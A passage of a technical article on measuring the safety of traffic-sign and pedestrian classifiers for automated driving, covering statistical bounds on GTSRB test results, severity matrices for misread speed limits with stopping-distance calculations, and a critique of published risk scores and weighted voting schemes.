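Some classes are much smaller than average. Stallkamp and colleagues dropped any class with fewer than nine physical signs and put about a quarter of each remaining class in the test set, so the smallest classes may have only two signs there, or 60 images. A perfect result on 60 images gives an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. The largest class makes up at most about 6% of the dataset, or roughly 750 test images, so a perfect result there gives a bound of 0.4%.

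These bounds also assume that the images are independent, which they aren't. The test set contains 30 images of each physical sign, so its 12,630 images show only 421 signs, about ten per class. The Institut für Neuroinformatik states that each real sign occurs only once in the dataset, so different groups of 30 show different signs. But the images within a group share the same graffiti, background and often bad light.

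In the worst case, the classifier gets all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong. An average class would then have only ten independent trials. The approximation $3/n$ is too rough for ten trials, but solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives a bound of 26%.

The true value is between 1% and 26%, and the errors of the winning committee in 2011 allow a rough estimate. Around 15 of its roughly 68 errors were on the one overexposed right-of-way sign. Even if the other 53 were all on different signs, which is the most favourable case, the variance in the number of errors per sign would be about four times what independent errors would produce.

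A standard correction from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of images,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of images per sign and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign. A denominator of four with $m = 30$ means that $\rho$ is about 0.1. An average class of 294 images is then worth about 74 independent ones, and the bound after a perfect result is 4%. This estimate relies heavily on one sign and one classifier, but it does show that a fairly weak correlation is enough to make the bound four times looser.

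If developers count each physical sign as one trial, they need about 3,000 different signs of one class to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Driving past the same signs more slowly produces more images but doesn't increase the number of trials. GTSRB, including its training images, has a little over 1,700 signs across all its classes.

### Conditions missing from the test set

A bound applies only to conditions that the test images cover. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) looked for gaps in GTSRB's coverage using a model that recognises stop signs. The model missed 3.33% of the stop signs in the original images.

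To calculate *k-projection coverage*, engineers label each image with its conditions, such as the weather and the lighting, and then find what share of all combinations of $k$ labels appears in the test set at least once. With $k = 2$, a test set with sunny days, sunny nights and rainy days but no rainy nights covers three of the four combinations, or 75%.

Snow was missing from the stop-sign images, so Sahu and Carlan added synthetic snow to them. The share of missed stop signs rose to 32.6%. They also generated images that activated combinations of the network's neurons that the original images had not, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these new images. Sahu and Carlan are looking for defects, so they treat a fall in the score as a sign that the new test images are good. However, the score on the enlarged test set no longer estimates how often a car would miss a stop sign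 on the road.

The synthetic images are a weak point in the study. Sahu and Carlan used them because they lacked the resources to collect real ones, and they don't settle whether synthetic images are an adequate substitute. Some of the images that activate unusual neurons may not resemble anything a car would encounter.

Coverage also has two weaknesses as a measure of test data. First, it depends on which labels the engineers thought of. In a second experiment, on finding railway tracks in images, the test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels although no image was labelled as foggy. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog, the overlap between the tracks the model marked and the real ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Second, as Sahu and Carlan acknowledge, a single image can cover a combination. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one correct answer shows only that the error rate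 is below 95%.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) examined what happens when a condition is present in the test data but rare. They tested an object detector on driving images containing 24,650 people and sorted the results by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
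| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the total, so missing them all would hardly change the overall recall. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result mainly as a shortage of data and recommend restricting the car's use in such fog or testing there first. The result looks worse than that, though, because if recall in fog were really 65%, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 such tests. As with the traffic signs, however, the 22 people may come from a handful of images, in which case the misses aren't independent.

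Sorting by situation also multiplies the number of images engineers need. With 43 classes and ten situations, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take about 1.3 million independent images, and the model would have to classify all of them correctly.

### Letting the model decline to answer

One way to reduce dangerous errors is to use the model's answer only when its score is far from the borderline. Gharib and Bondavalli propose this in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* because they consider the standard measures inadequate for systems whose failure can injure or kill. In their view, recall, precision and F1 emphasize correct answers at the expense of wrong ones. They cite the self-driving Uber car that failed to identify a pedestrian and killed her. False alarms matter too, since braking for a pedestrian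 who isn't there may cause anything from a minor jolt to a fatal crash.

Their criticism is only partly right. Recall is one minus the share of pedestrians the detector misses, so it does account for misses, but it doesn't measure how bad each one is.

Gharib and Bondavalli consider a detector that scores each observation and classifies it as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Normally it outputs "pedestrian" if the score is above a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more pedestrians but causes more false alarms, so no setting reduces both errors. They therefore use two thresholds. The system outputs "pedestrian" above the upper one, "no pedestrian" below the lower one, and "I do not know" in between. Engineers set the thresholds so that the remaining wrong outputs stay within a tolerable hazard rate.

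They then define new measures, including the share of real pedestrians that the detector confidently finds and the share of all observations for which it gives an answer. Another is the share of real pedestrians "lost" to the middle zone:

$$\text{TP lost rate} = \frac{P - TP}{P} = \frac{NP_P}{P}$$

Here $P$ is the number of real pedestrians and $NP_P$ is the number for whom the system answers "I do not know". Suppose a test has 1,000 pedestrians, and the system answers yes for 870, "I do not know" for 128 and no for 2. The first fraction is 13.0% and the second is 12.8%. The difference comes from the two pedestrians the system confidently missed, which is the most dangerous outcome in the test. Gharib and Bondavalli assume that the thresholds make such errors too rare to matter, and none of their new measures counts them.

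Engineers would still have to show that these errors are rare. For the strictest safety level, Gharib and Bondavalli give a tolerable hazard rate between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$, which the standards express per hour. By the rule of three, showing a rate below $10^{-8}$ by testing alone would take 300 million failure-free hours. *On the Evaluation Measures* is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show whether any detector could meet such a limit and still answer often enough to be useful.

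Declining to answer can also be dangerous. If a car gets no answer for a 30 sign at the edge of a village, it may carry on at 60. Sahu and Carlan found that a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images cut the share of missed stop signs in synthetic snow from 32.6% to 7.9%. But the 7.9% covers only the images the monitor accepted, and when it rejects an image of a stop sign, the car still hasn't recognized the sign.

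### Carrying the uncertainty into a safety argument

Even a carefully measured recall is uncertain, and a safety case should reflect that. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe AI systems, and the University of York do this with *subjective logic*. This is a way of calculating with opinions, each of which divides a total of 1 into belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the formulas for $r$ successes and $s$ failures:

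$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

$W$ is a constant, usually 2, that determines how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the example of a network that recognised 470 construction signs and missed 10, a recall of 98%. With $W = 2$, belief is 0.975, disbelief 0.021 and uncertainty 0.004. A network that recognised 47 and missed 1 would have the same recall but about ten times the uncertainty.

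Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the true recall. For the 480 construction signs, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 96%, and Fraunhofer IKS suggests using this instead of the measured 98%. The researchers then include the network's calibration, measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The score of 0.004 is very good, but it is also uncertain, and combining it with the recall lowers the cautious estimate to about 95%.

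*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) concludes from experiments that metrics reported as single numbers tend to overestimate a model's performance. Sample size alone wouldn't cause this, because recall measured on a fair random sample is right on average. Using the lower end of the interval is a deliberately cautious choice.

Subjective logic gives almost the same bound as the rule of three. After $n$ correct answers and no errors, the same distribution puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at almost exactly $3/n$. Its advantage is that engineers can combine this uncertainty with other doubts, such as doubts about data quality, and carry the result through to the claims in a safety argument. Like the rule of three, its formulas assume that the test samples are independent, so thirty images of one sign reduce $u$ as much as images of thirty different signs.

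It also matters which claim the opinion is about. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. They assign a belief of 0.956 to the claim about the model's performance, before adding some uncertainty for the quality of the dataset. That figure is roughly the probability that the detector finds the next cone, whereas the probability that it meets a requirement depends on the recall required. Given the same counts, there is about a 93% probability that the true recall is above 95%, but less than a 0.1% probability that it is above 97%. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) present a method for judging from uncertain metrics whether a model meets a quantitative safety requirement.

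Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also update the opinion while the system is running, which they demonstrate in a driving simulator. They divide the drive into windows of ten frames and count a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Belief rises slowly while there are no failures and drops as soon as one occurs. Simply adding up successes and failures would let a long good record outweigh a sudden run of misses, and the researchers consider a prompt reaction more important than an exact probability.

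All of these opinions are based on successes and failures, so a 40 read as 30 and a 40 read as 70 both add one to $s$. Subjective logic also allows opinions with a separate belief for each of several outcomes, which Herd, Kelly and Trapp use for the weather. Engineers could use the same form for a row of the confusion matrix to separate 40 → 30 from 40 → 70, but this would still treat the two errors as equally serious. Herd and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own counts, where missing a nearby pedestrian in plain view counts the same as missing a distant, mostly hidden one. They suggest weighting the evidence by severity, but expect this to require more data.

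## Rating how bad each confusion is

To weight errors by severity, engineers first have to decide how severe each kind is. They can record this in a *severity matrix*, which has the same rows and columns as a confusion matrix, but each cell holds a severity level or a numerical penalty instead of a count. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, they need 1,806 ratings.

Each rating depends on how the car acts on the wrong label and whom that action may hurt. It has to take into account the true class as well as the predicted one, since "70" is correct on one road and dangerous on another. Errors of the same size can also need different ratings, because a car that mistakes a 40 sign for a 70 speeds up, while the reverse mistake makes it slow down.

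### From a misread speed limit to a collision

The car from the earlier examples drives at whatever speed limit its classifier reports. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives Britain's official guidance on stopping distances, and Carbuyer's *Stopping distances explained* lists the figures in metres. The thinking distance is how far the car travels before the driver starts to brake.

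| Speed | Thinking distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6 m | 6 m | 12 m |
| 30 mph | 9 m | 14 m | 23 m |
| 40 mph | 12 m | 24 m | 36 m |
| 60 mph | 18 m | 55 m | 73 m |
| 70 mph | 21 m | 75 m | 96 m |

Suppose someone steps into the road 36 metres ahead on a street with a 40 mph limit. At 40 mph the car stops just in time. If the classifier has read the sign as 30, the car stops with 13 metres to spare. If it has read the sign as 70, the car travels 21 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 15 of the 75 metres it needs. Braking removes about the same amount of kinetic energy ($\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$) over each metre, so the car still has four-fifths of its energy when it hits the person, at a speed of

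$$70 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{15}{75}} \approx 63 \text{ mph}$$

The same physics explains the braking distances. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives the braking distance as $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the car's speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A car at 70 mph has $(70/40)^2 \approx 3.1$ times the energy of a car at 40 mph, so it needs about 3.1 times the distance to brake. A car at 30 mph has 0.56 times the energy of a car at 40 mph. Rain can reduce $\mu$ from about 0.7 to 0.4, which lengthens all the braking distances but doesn't change these ratios.

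The stopping distances are less certain. According to the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), the official figures haven't changed since the 1960s. They assume that drivers react in 0.67 seconds, whereas Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* gives an average of 1.5 seconds, and an automated car may react faster than either. But the reaction time hardly affects the comparison. If the person steps out at exactly the distance in which a car at 40 mph could stop, the car at 70 mph hits them at about 58 mph if it reacts instantly and at about 68 mph if it takes 1.5 seconds.

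The same calculation applies to a 20 read as a 30, which the speed-sign requirement doesn't forbid. If a child runs out 12 metres ahead, a car at 20 mph stops just in time, but a car at 30 mph hits the child at about 27 mph. Reading a 60 as a 70 would cause a faster collision, at about 39 mph, if someone stepped out 73 metres ahead. But people are less likely to step in front of a car on a 60 mph road than outside a school. How bad a confusion is therefore depends on who is likely to be in the way as well as on the two speeds.

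### When reading too low is dangerous

Now suppose the car is doing 70 mph on a motorway and reads a 70 sign as 30. It brakes hard, and the driver behind has no reason to expect this. If that driver reacts after $\tau$ seconds and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

$$\text{gap lost} = \tau \times (v_{\text{before}} - v_{\text{after}})$$

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 27 metres. A driver who keeps the recommended two-second gap starts 63 metres behind and still has 36 metres left. But the AA found that a third of drivers don't know about the two-second rule or ignore it. A driver only one second behind would end up less than 5 metres from the car in front, and would probably hit it if their brakes were weaker or they were looking away.

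| Confusion | Energy compared with driving at the true limit | Gap lost by the driver behind |
|---|---|---|
| 40 → 30 | 0.56 times | 7 m |
| 40 → 70 | 3.1 times | none |
| 70 → 40 | 0.33 times | 20 m |
| 70 → 30 | 0.18 times | 27 m |

Misreading a 40 sign as 30 (40 → 30) is a minor error in most traffic. 40 → 70 and 70 → 40 are both dangerous, but 40 → 70 mainly endangers people in front of the car, and 70 → 40 mainly endangers people behind it. There's no reason to expect the two to be equally severe, so an engineer has to rate each direction separately. Liu, Kamale and colleagues give a related example in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023): reading a 30 mph sign as a stop sign is more dangerous than reading it as 15 mph.

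Engineers can also make an error less severe by changing how the car responds to it. If the car coasted down to a lower limit instead of braking, the driver behind would have time to slow down, so misreading a 70 sign as 30 would be less dangerous even if the classifier did it just as often. A severity matrix therefore applies to one design of car, and engineers need to review it when they change the software that acts on the labels.

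### Three ways to fill the matrix

Engineers can calculate a collision speed for a misread speed limit, but this is much harder for a stop sign misread as a roundabout sign. Researchers have instead used expert judgement, accident costs and traffic law to rate confusions.

Gao and colleagues used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, with the causes and effects of each. Their worksheet for a sign-recognition system has eight failure modes, including slow processing, a blocked camera and no output at all. For a sign in the wrong class, the effects they list include abrupt braking and abrupt acceleration. FMEA normally rates each failure on its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it does harm. Gao and colleagues left out detection because the system works in real time, and gave each confusion one of three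 severity levels:

- Level 0 errors pose no safety risk, such as mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign.
- Level 1 errors have minor effects and are unlikely to cause an accident.
- Level 2 errors may lead to a serious accident, such as mistaking a speed limit of 30 for 80.

They did this for GTSRB and for ArTS, another set of sign images, with 24 classes. That makes 2,358 ratings in total.

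Liu and colleagues gave each confusion a cost in euros. They chose ten types of sign from GTSRB and assigned each an action, such as "go slow" with caution for a construction sign. For the costs, they drew on a 2010 study by Ayuso, Guillén and Alcañiz on how traffic violations affect the cost of accidents with victims, and combined items such as fines and damage to vehicles. Costs, unlike levels, measure how many times worse one error is than another, so an error that costs €200,000 is twice as bad as one that costs €100,000. Liu and colleagues describe the costs as user-specific, so another developer could substitute different ones.

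*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) derives object categories from Germany's road traffic regulations. It lists what the rules require a car to do about each kind of object, such as letting pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. It then merges kinds of object that have identical requirements, so trees and walls can share a category. This produces 39 legal categories, including one for objects that no rule covers.

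They then arranged the categories in a tree, with "no requirements" at the root and stricter categories further down. Where a category could go in several places, they used the official catalogue of traffic penalties to choose one. They also added six categories for collision safety, because hitting a cyclist, for example, is likely to cause worse injuries than hitting another car.

| | Gao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Mori and colleagues |
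|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Judgement about effects | Costs of accidents | Requirements in German traffic law |
| Scale | 0, 1 or 2 | Euros | Mostly critical or not |
| Classes | 43 signs (GTSRB) and 24 signs (ArTS) | 10 signs | 39 categories of object |
| Separate speed limits? | Yes | No, one class for all of them | No separate types of sign |

Only Gao and colleagues rate how bad it is to misread one speed limit as another. ArTS has no 70 sign, but they put misreading 40 as 30 at level 1 and misreading 40 as 80 at level 2.

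### Ratings that look wrong

For five pairs of GTSRB signs, Gao and colleagues give these severity levels in each direction.

| First sign | Second sign | First read as second | Second read as first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 | Limit of 120 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit of 120 | Stop | 2 | 2 |
| Limit of 120 | Go right | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | Danger | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Go right | 0 | 0 |

The most worrying rating is level 0, meaning no safety risk, for a stop sign read as "go right". A car that makes this mistake may turn into crossing traffic without stopping. On ArTS, Gao and colleagues rate the similar confusion of "stop" with "front or right" as 1. That confusion may be worse because it also lets the car drive straight across the junction, but this would justify a higher rating for "front or right", not a zero for "go right". Even level 1 seems too low for driving through a stop sign. Because level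 0 errors add nothing to the risk score that Gao and colleagues calculate, a classifier could read every stop sign as "go right" without raising its score.

Other zeros are hard to defend. A "go right" sign misread as a speed limit of 120 gets a 0 on GTSRB, while "front or right" misread as 100 gets a 1 on ArTS. We should expect some inconsistency with more than 2,000 ratings to fill in. A second team could rate the same pairs independently, and the engineers could then discuss every cell where the two teams disagreed.

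The equal ratings for 60 → 120 and 120 → 60 are easier to justify. Doubling the car's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. If the car suddenly braked from 120 to 60 km/h, a driver behind with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would get 25 metres closer before reacting. Both errors could cause a serious accident, so both meet the definition of level 2, but a three-level scale can't show which is worse.

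Gao and colleagues assign level 1 to confusing a speed limit in ArTS (30, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100) with the next one up or down, and level 2 to any larger error. For readings that are too high, these levels happen to separate the errors that more than double the car's kinetic energy from those that don't. Driving at the next limit up multiplies the energy by between 1.4 and 1.8, while larger errors multiply it by at least 2.25. This reasoning doesn't apply to readings that are too low, but the same levels apply, so a 40 read as 30 is rated the same as a 40 read as 50.

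The cost table of Liu and colleagues has a different problem, because it isn't clear whether the rows or the columns are the true signs. They write that misreading a speed limit as a stop sign costs more than misreading it as a construction sign. They also define the rows as the true signs and the columns as the predicted ones. But the table then gives the opposite order, with €103,000 for "stop" and €121,000 for "construction" (assuming "SS" means "stop sign", which seems likely). If the rows are the predicted signs, the order agrees with the text.

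| Cost in thousands of euros | Rows are the true signs | Rows are the predicted signs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit → stop | 103 | 135 |
| Speed limit → construction | 121 | 102 |
| Average for a wrong answer of "roundabout" | 155 | 98 |

Assuming that the table was printed with its rows and columns swapped would resolve one mismatch but create another. The paper describes the potential loss for the roundabout label as relatively high. This fits its stated definition, under which "roundabout" has the highest average loss of the ten labels when it is the wrong answer. If the rows are the predicted signs, the average for "roundabout" is only moderate.

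Some entries look doubtful. Liu and colleagues write that construction signs and two other signs, abbreviated AT and RR, call for the same action, so confusing them carries no penalty. But four of the six entries for these confusions are between €30,000 and €50,000. The largest cost in the table, €500,000, is for a confusion between "do not enter" and RR. The other errors in that row cost €99,500 to €117,000, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why this one costs over four times as much.

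A more basic problem is that the costs seem to describe accidents that have already happened, which would explain why most of them fall between €40,000 and €200,000. The expected harm from a misread sign also depends on how often it leads to an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that one 40 → 30 error in a million causes an accident, that one 40 → 70 error in a thousand does, and that each accident costs €100,000. The average cost is then €0.10 per 40 → 30 error and €100 per 40 → 70 error, but a table of accident costs would list both confusions at €100,000.

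### Are grades necessary?

Mori and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need a fine scale. They looked for *conservative estimates*, wrong answers that are acceptable because they err on the side of caution. They found only four candidate places in their tree and rejected two of them, because a car that is wrong about being on a motorway or in a built-up area badly misjudges the speed limit. They conclude that most confusions between legal categories make the car break a rule and therefore count as critical.

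This result follows partly from how they built the categories. They merged any objects that called for the same behaviour, so any two remaining categories differ in at least one requirement. A car that confuses two categories will therefore usually ignore a rule that applies or follow one that doesn't. The finding is still useful because it suggests that engineers should first ask which classes the car needs to distinguish. They could then justify giving a zero to confusions between classes that call for the same behaviour.

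But breaking a rule doesn't always cause harm, and some violations are much worse than others. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that a violation's severity depends on the rule. The penalties they use to arrange their tree are also graded. They typically increase from simple infringement to obstructing others to damaging property, and can be harsher for injuring someone through negligence.

For speed limits, a yes-or-no rating would be as crude as the list of forbidden confusions. A car that obeys a limit of 30 also obeys a limit of 40, so 40 → 30 breaks no speed limit and might count as a conservative estimate. 40 → 50 and 40 → 70 would both be rated critical because they break the limit, although a car at 70 has almost twice the kinetic energy of a car at 50. Engineers could use the law to determine which direction is illegal, but they would need something like the stopping-distance calculation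 to determine how dangerous each error is.

Mori and colleagues also explain why distance in a tree of classes is a poor substitute for a severity matrix. Some researchers measure how bad an error is by how far apart the two classes are in such a tree. This distance is the same in both directions, even though mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

### What a pair of classes leaves out

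Gao and colleagues list "no output" in their worksheet, but their severity matrix covers only signs that the classifier puts in the wrong class, so it has no entry for a sign that the car never detects. Engineers could add a column for missed signs, but they couldn't fill it with a single rating per sign. A car that misses a sign probably keeps to the previous limit, so the severity depends on what that limit was. Missing a 30 sign has much the same effect as reading it as 60 if the previous limit was 60, but no effect if the limit was already 30.

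The classifier can also be right about a sign that doesn't apply to the car. Suppose a car on a motorway detects a 40 sign on the exit road beside it, classifies it correctly and slows to 40. Anyone behind faces the same danger as if the car had misclassified a 70 sign as a 40, but a confusion matrix would count the classification as correct.

Speed and traffic also affect how bad a confusion is. Mori and colleagues leave speed out of their categories because it varies and drivers may break the limit. Engineers could make a separate matrix for each situation, but even four situations would require 7,224 ratings for GTSRB. They could instead rate each confusion by its worst plausible outcome, which is cautious but would put many confusions at the top level and make the matrix less useful for comparing classifiers. Or they could rate the average outcome, but then they would need to know how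 often each situation occurs.

The position of an error matters too, most clearly in *semantic segmentation*, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The usual score is the share of pixels classified correctly. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) argue in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that this score ignores whether wrong pixels are scattered or clumped together, and whether they lie in the car's path. One wrong pixel rarely matters. In their example, an image 1,080 pixels high covers 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so each pixel covers less than a centimetre. But a clump of wrong pixels in front of the car could be a misclassified person.

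Their test has three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region at the bottom centre of the image, which covers 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Ignore errors along the edges of objects if the network has chosen the class on the other side of the edge. The car's software should already leave a safety margin around objects.
3. Look for any square of at least 20 by 20 pixels in which half or more of the remaining pixels are wrong. If there is one, the image is unsafe.

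Checking only the smallest squares would not be enough. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, every 2-by-2-pixel square has at most one wrong pixel, or 25%, but a 3-by-3 square has four, or 44%. With a limit of 40%, only the larger square would fail. Checking every size would be slow, so they use the number of errors to rule out sizes. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels, no square with sides of 142 pixels or more can be half wrong. If the worst square with sides of 141 pixels has 1,000 wrong pixels, they can skip to sides of 44 pixels.

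They tried the test on Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. Of the two images they show, one with about 86% of its pixels classified correctly failed the test, while one with about 84% passed. These two results show that pixel accuracy can rank images in the wrong order, but not how often this happens.

Cheng and colleagues treat all confusions between classes as equally serious, though they invite readers to add weights. Their critical region is also crude because it depends only on position in the image. If a child waiting at the kerb were outside the region, the network could label the whole child as pavement and the test would ignore the error.

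## Combining severity and frequency into one score

A severity matrix rates how severe each confusion is, and a confusion matrix counts how often it happened. To compare classifiers, Gao and colleagues multiply the two matrices cell by cell and add up the results to get a *risk score*.

### The calculation

The severity levels first have to become numbers. Gao and colleagues use 0 for level 0, 1 for level 1 and 10 for level 2. If $S_{ij}$ is the number for reading class $i$ as class $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is again the count of that confusion, then

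$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_l C_{kl}}, \qquad R_{ij} = S_{ij} \times P_{ij}, \qquad \text{risk score} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}$$

Correct answers have a severity of 0. A last step turns the risk score into a *safety score*, which is higher for safer classifiers:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{risk score}}$$

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, made 45 severe errors (level 2) and 155 minor ones (level 1) on 6,315 images of signs. Its risk score is

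$$\frac{45 \times 10 + 155 \times 1}{6315} = \frac{605}{6315} \approx 0.096$$

and its safety score is 91.26%. AlexNet's accuracy was 94.17%, which means about 368 errors altogether. The remaining 168 were at level 0 and added nothing to the risk.

A safety score of 91.26% is not an accuracy, or a percentage of anything else. A classifier that made a severe error on every image would have a risk score of 10 and a safety score of 1/11, or 9%. A classifier that answered "danger" for every sign would have a safety score above 50%, although nearly all its answers would be wrong. Its risk score would be below 1, because no sign misread as "danger" is rated above level 1 in the full severity matrix that Gao and colleagues give for GTSRB.

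In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) suggests making such scores easier to interpret by dividing a classifier's average cost by that of the best classifier that gives the same answer for every input. If the result is above 1, the developers would do better to use that constant answer than the classifier. Ferrer's average cost has the same form as the risk score, and she shows that the ordinary error rate is the special case in which every error has a cost of 1. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore equivalent to using a severity matrix with the same number in every cell off the diagonal.

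### Three networks and a vote

Gao and colleagues developed the score to weight the votes of several networks on each sign. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 separately on the GTSRB training images and split the 12,630 test images into two halves. On one half, they measured each network's risk score and gave the network a voting weight inversely proportional to it. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. They tested the combined system on the other half.

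They tried two kinds of vote. In *hard voting*, each network votes for one class. In *soft voting*, the system adds up the probabilities that the networks give each class. Suppose the networks see a 50 sign and divide their probability between "50" and "80" as follows.

| Network | "50" | "80" |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| VGG16 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Simple sum | 1.4 | 1.6 |
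| Weighted sum | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Simple soft voting outputs "80" because AlexNet's confidence is so high. Weighted soft voting reduces AlexNet's influence and outputs "50". The severity ratings affect the result only through the three weights, so they don't make the system require stronger evidence for "80" than for "30".

For comparison, Gao and colleagues gave the severity matrix and the confusion matrices to GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), and asked it for weights. Its weights were more even, at 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419. The table shows the results on the 6,315 evaluation images, with both the printed safety score and the score calculated from the counts.

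| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety, printed | Safety, from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 91.26% | 91.26% |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 96.02% | 96.02% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 96.98% | 96.97% |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 96.69% | 96.54% |
| Weighted vote | 97.13% | 16 | 27 | 96.96% | 97.12% |
| Simple soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 97.12% | 97.12% |
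| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% | 97.92% |
| Weighted vote, LLM weights | 98.24% | 15 | 42 | 97.05% | 97.05% |
| Weighted soft vote, LLM weights | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% | 97.35% |

The printed safety score for EfficientNetB0 differs by only 0.01 percentage points from the score calculated from its counts, but the differences for the majority vote and the weighted vote are too large to be due to rounding. The majority vote's printed score of 96.69% matches 16 severe errors, not the 17 reported, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

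The majority vote is also at a disadvantage because, when all three networks disagree, Gao and colleagues use the answer from AlexNet, the riskiest of the three. Any two of the LLM's weights add up to more than the third, so hard voting with those weights gives the same answer as the majority vote whenever two networks agree. When all three disagree, it uses EfficientNetB0's answer instead of AlexNet's. This one difference must account for the gap between 97.88% and 98.24%, or about 23 images.

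### When accuracy and safety disagree

As printed, the weighted vote is less accurate than VGG16 (97.13% against 97.37%) but makes fewer severe errors (16 against 20). If these figures are right, a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the more dangerous system.

But the 97.13% accuracy given for the weighted vote is probably a misprint for 98.13%. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so the other two networks can't outvote it, and the weighted vote always gives the same answers as EfficientNetB0 alone. It should therefore have the same accuracy, 98.13%, and the same 17 severe errors. An earlier workshop paper by Gao, Wen and Machida, *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, also has 97.13%, so the misprint may have been carried over. When Gao and colleagues later repeated the test on a new random split of the same images, the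 weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 had identical results.

The comparison between the two weighted soft votes is a more reliable example. The vote with LLM weights is more accurate than the one with safety-based weights (98.50% against 98.40%), but it makes 13 severe errors against 11 and 42 minor errors against 24. On the new split, the vote with LLM weights was again more accurate (98.61% against 98.35%) and again had the lower safety score (97.15% against 97.41%).

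The differences in severe errors are small, though. Counts of 13 and 11 differ by two images, and GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so a single sign could account for the difference. AlexNet made 45 severe errors on the first evaluation half and 33 on the second, although both halves came from the same test set.

The split is another weakness. Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the test images and removed the information about which ones show the same sign, to stop contestants from using it. Without that information, a random split puts images of practically every sign in both halves, so Gao and colleagues tested their weights on the same signposts they had used to set them. This probably didn't distort the results much, because they had only three weights to set.

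### Why should a severe error count ten times as much?

Gao and colleagues chose 10 to penalise severe errors more heavily, but they don't derive it from accident data. A different value can change which system looks safer.

For the printed counts, the weighted vote has $16 \times 10 + 27 = 187$ points of risk, and the simple soft vote has $14 \times 10 + 47 = 187$. They tie exactly. If a severe error counted 9, the weighted vote would be safer, and if it counted 11, the simple soft vote would be. In general, if system X makes $s_X$ severe and $m_X$ minor errors, and system Y makes $s_Y$ and $m_Y$, they tie when a severe error counts

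$$\frac{m_Y - m_X}{s_X - s_Y}$$

times as much as a minor one. Here that is $(47-27)/(16-14) = 10$.

The weighted vote's count is doubtful, as we saw, but the second split has a similar tie, and every safety score printed for that split matches its counts. The table gives each system's risk points when a severe error counts as 2, 10 or 50 points. Dividing the risk points by 6,315 gives the risk score.

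| System, second split | Severe | Minor | Points at 2 | Points at 10 | Points at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted soft vote | 14 | 28 | 56 | 168 | 728 |
| Weighted vote | 16 | 25 | 57 | 185 | 825 |
| Weighted soft vote, LLM weights | 14 | 45 | 73 | 185 | 745 |
| Weighted vote, LLM weights | 14 | 46 | 74 | 186 | 746 |
| Simple soft vote | 15 | 52 | 82 | 202 | 802 |
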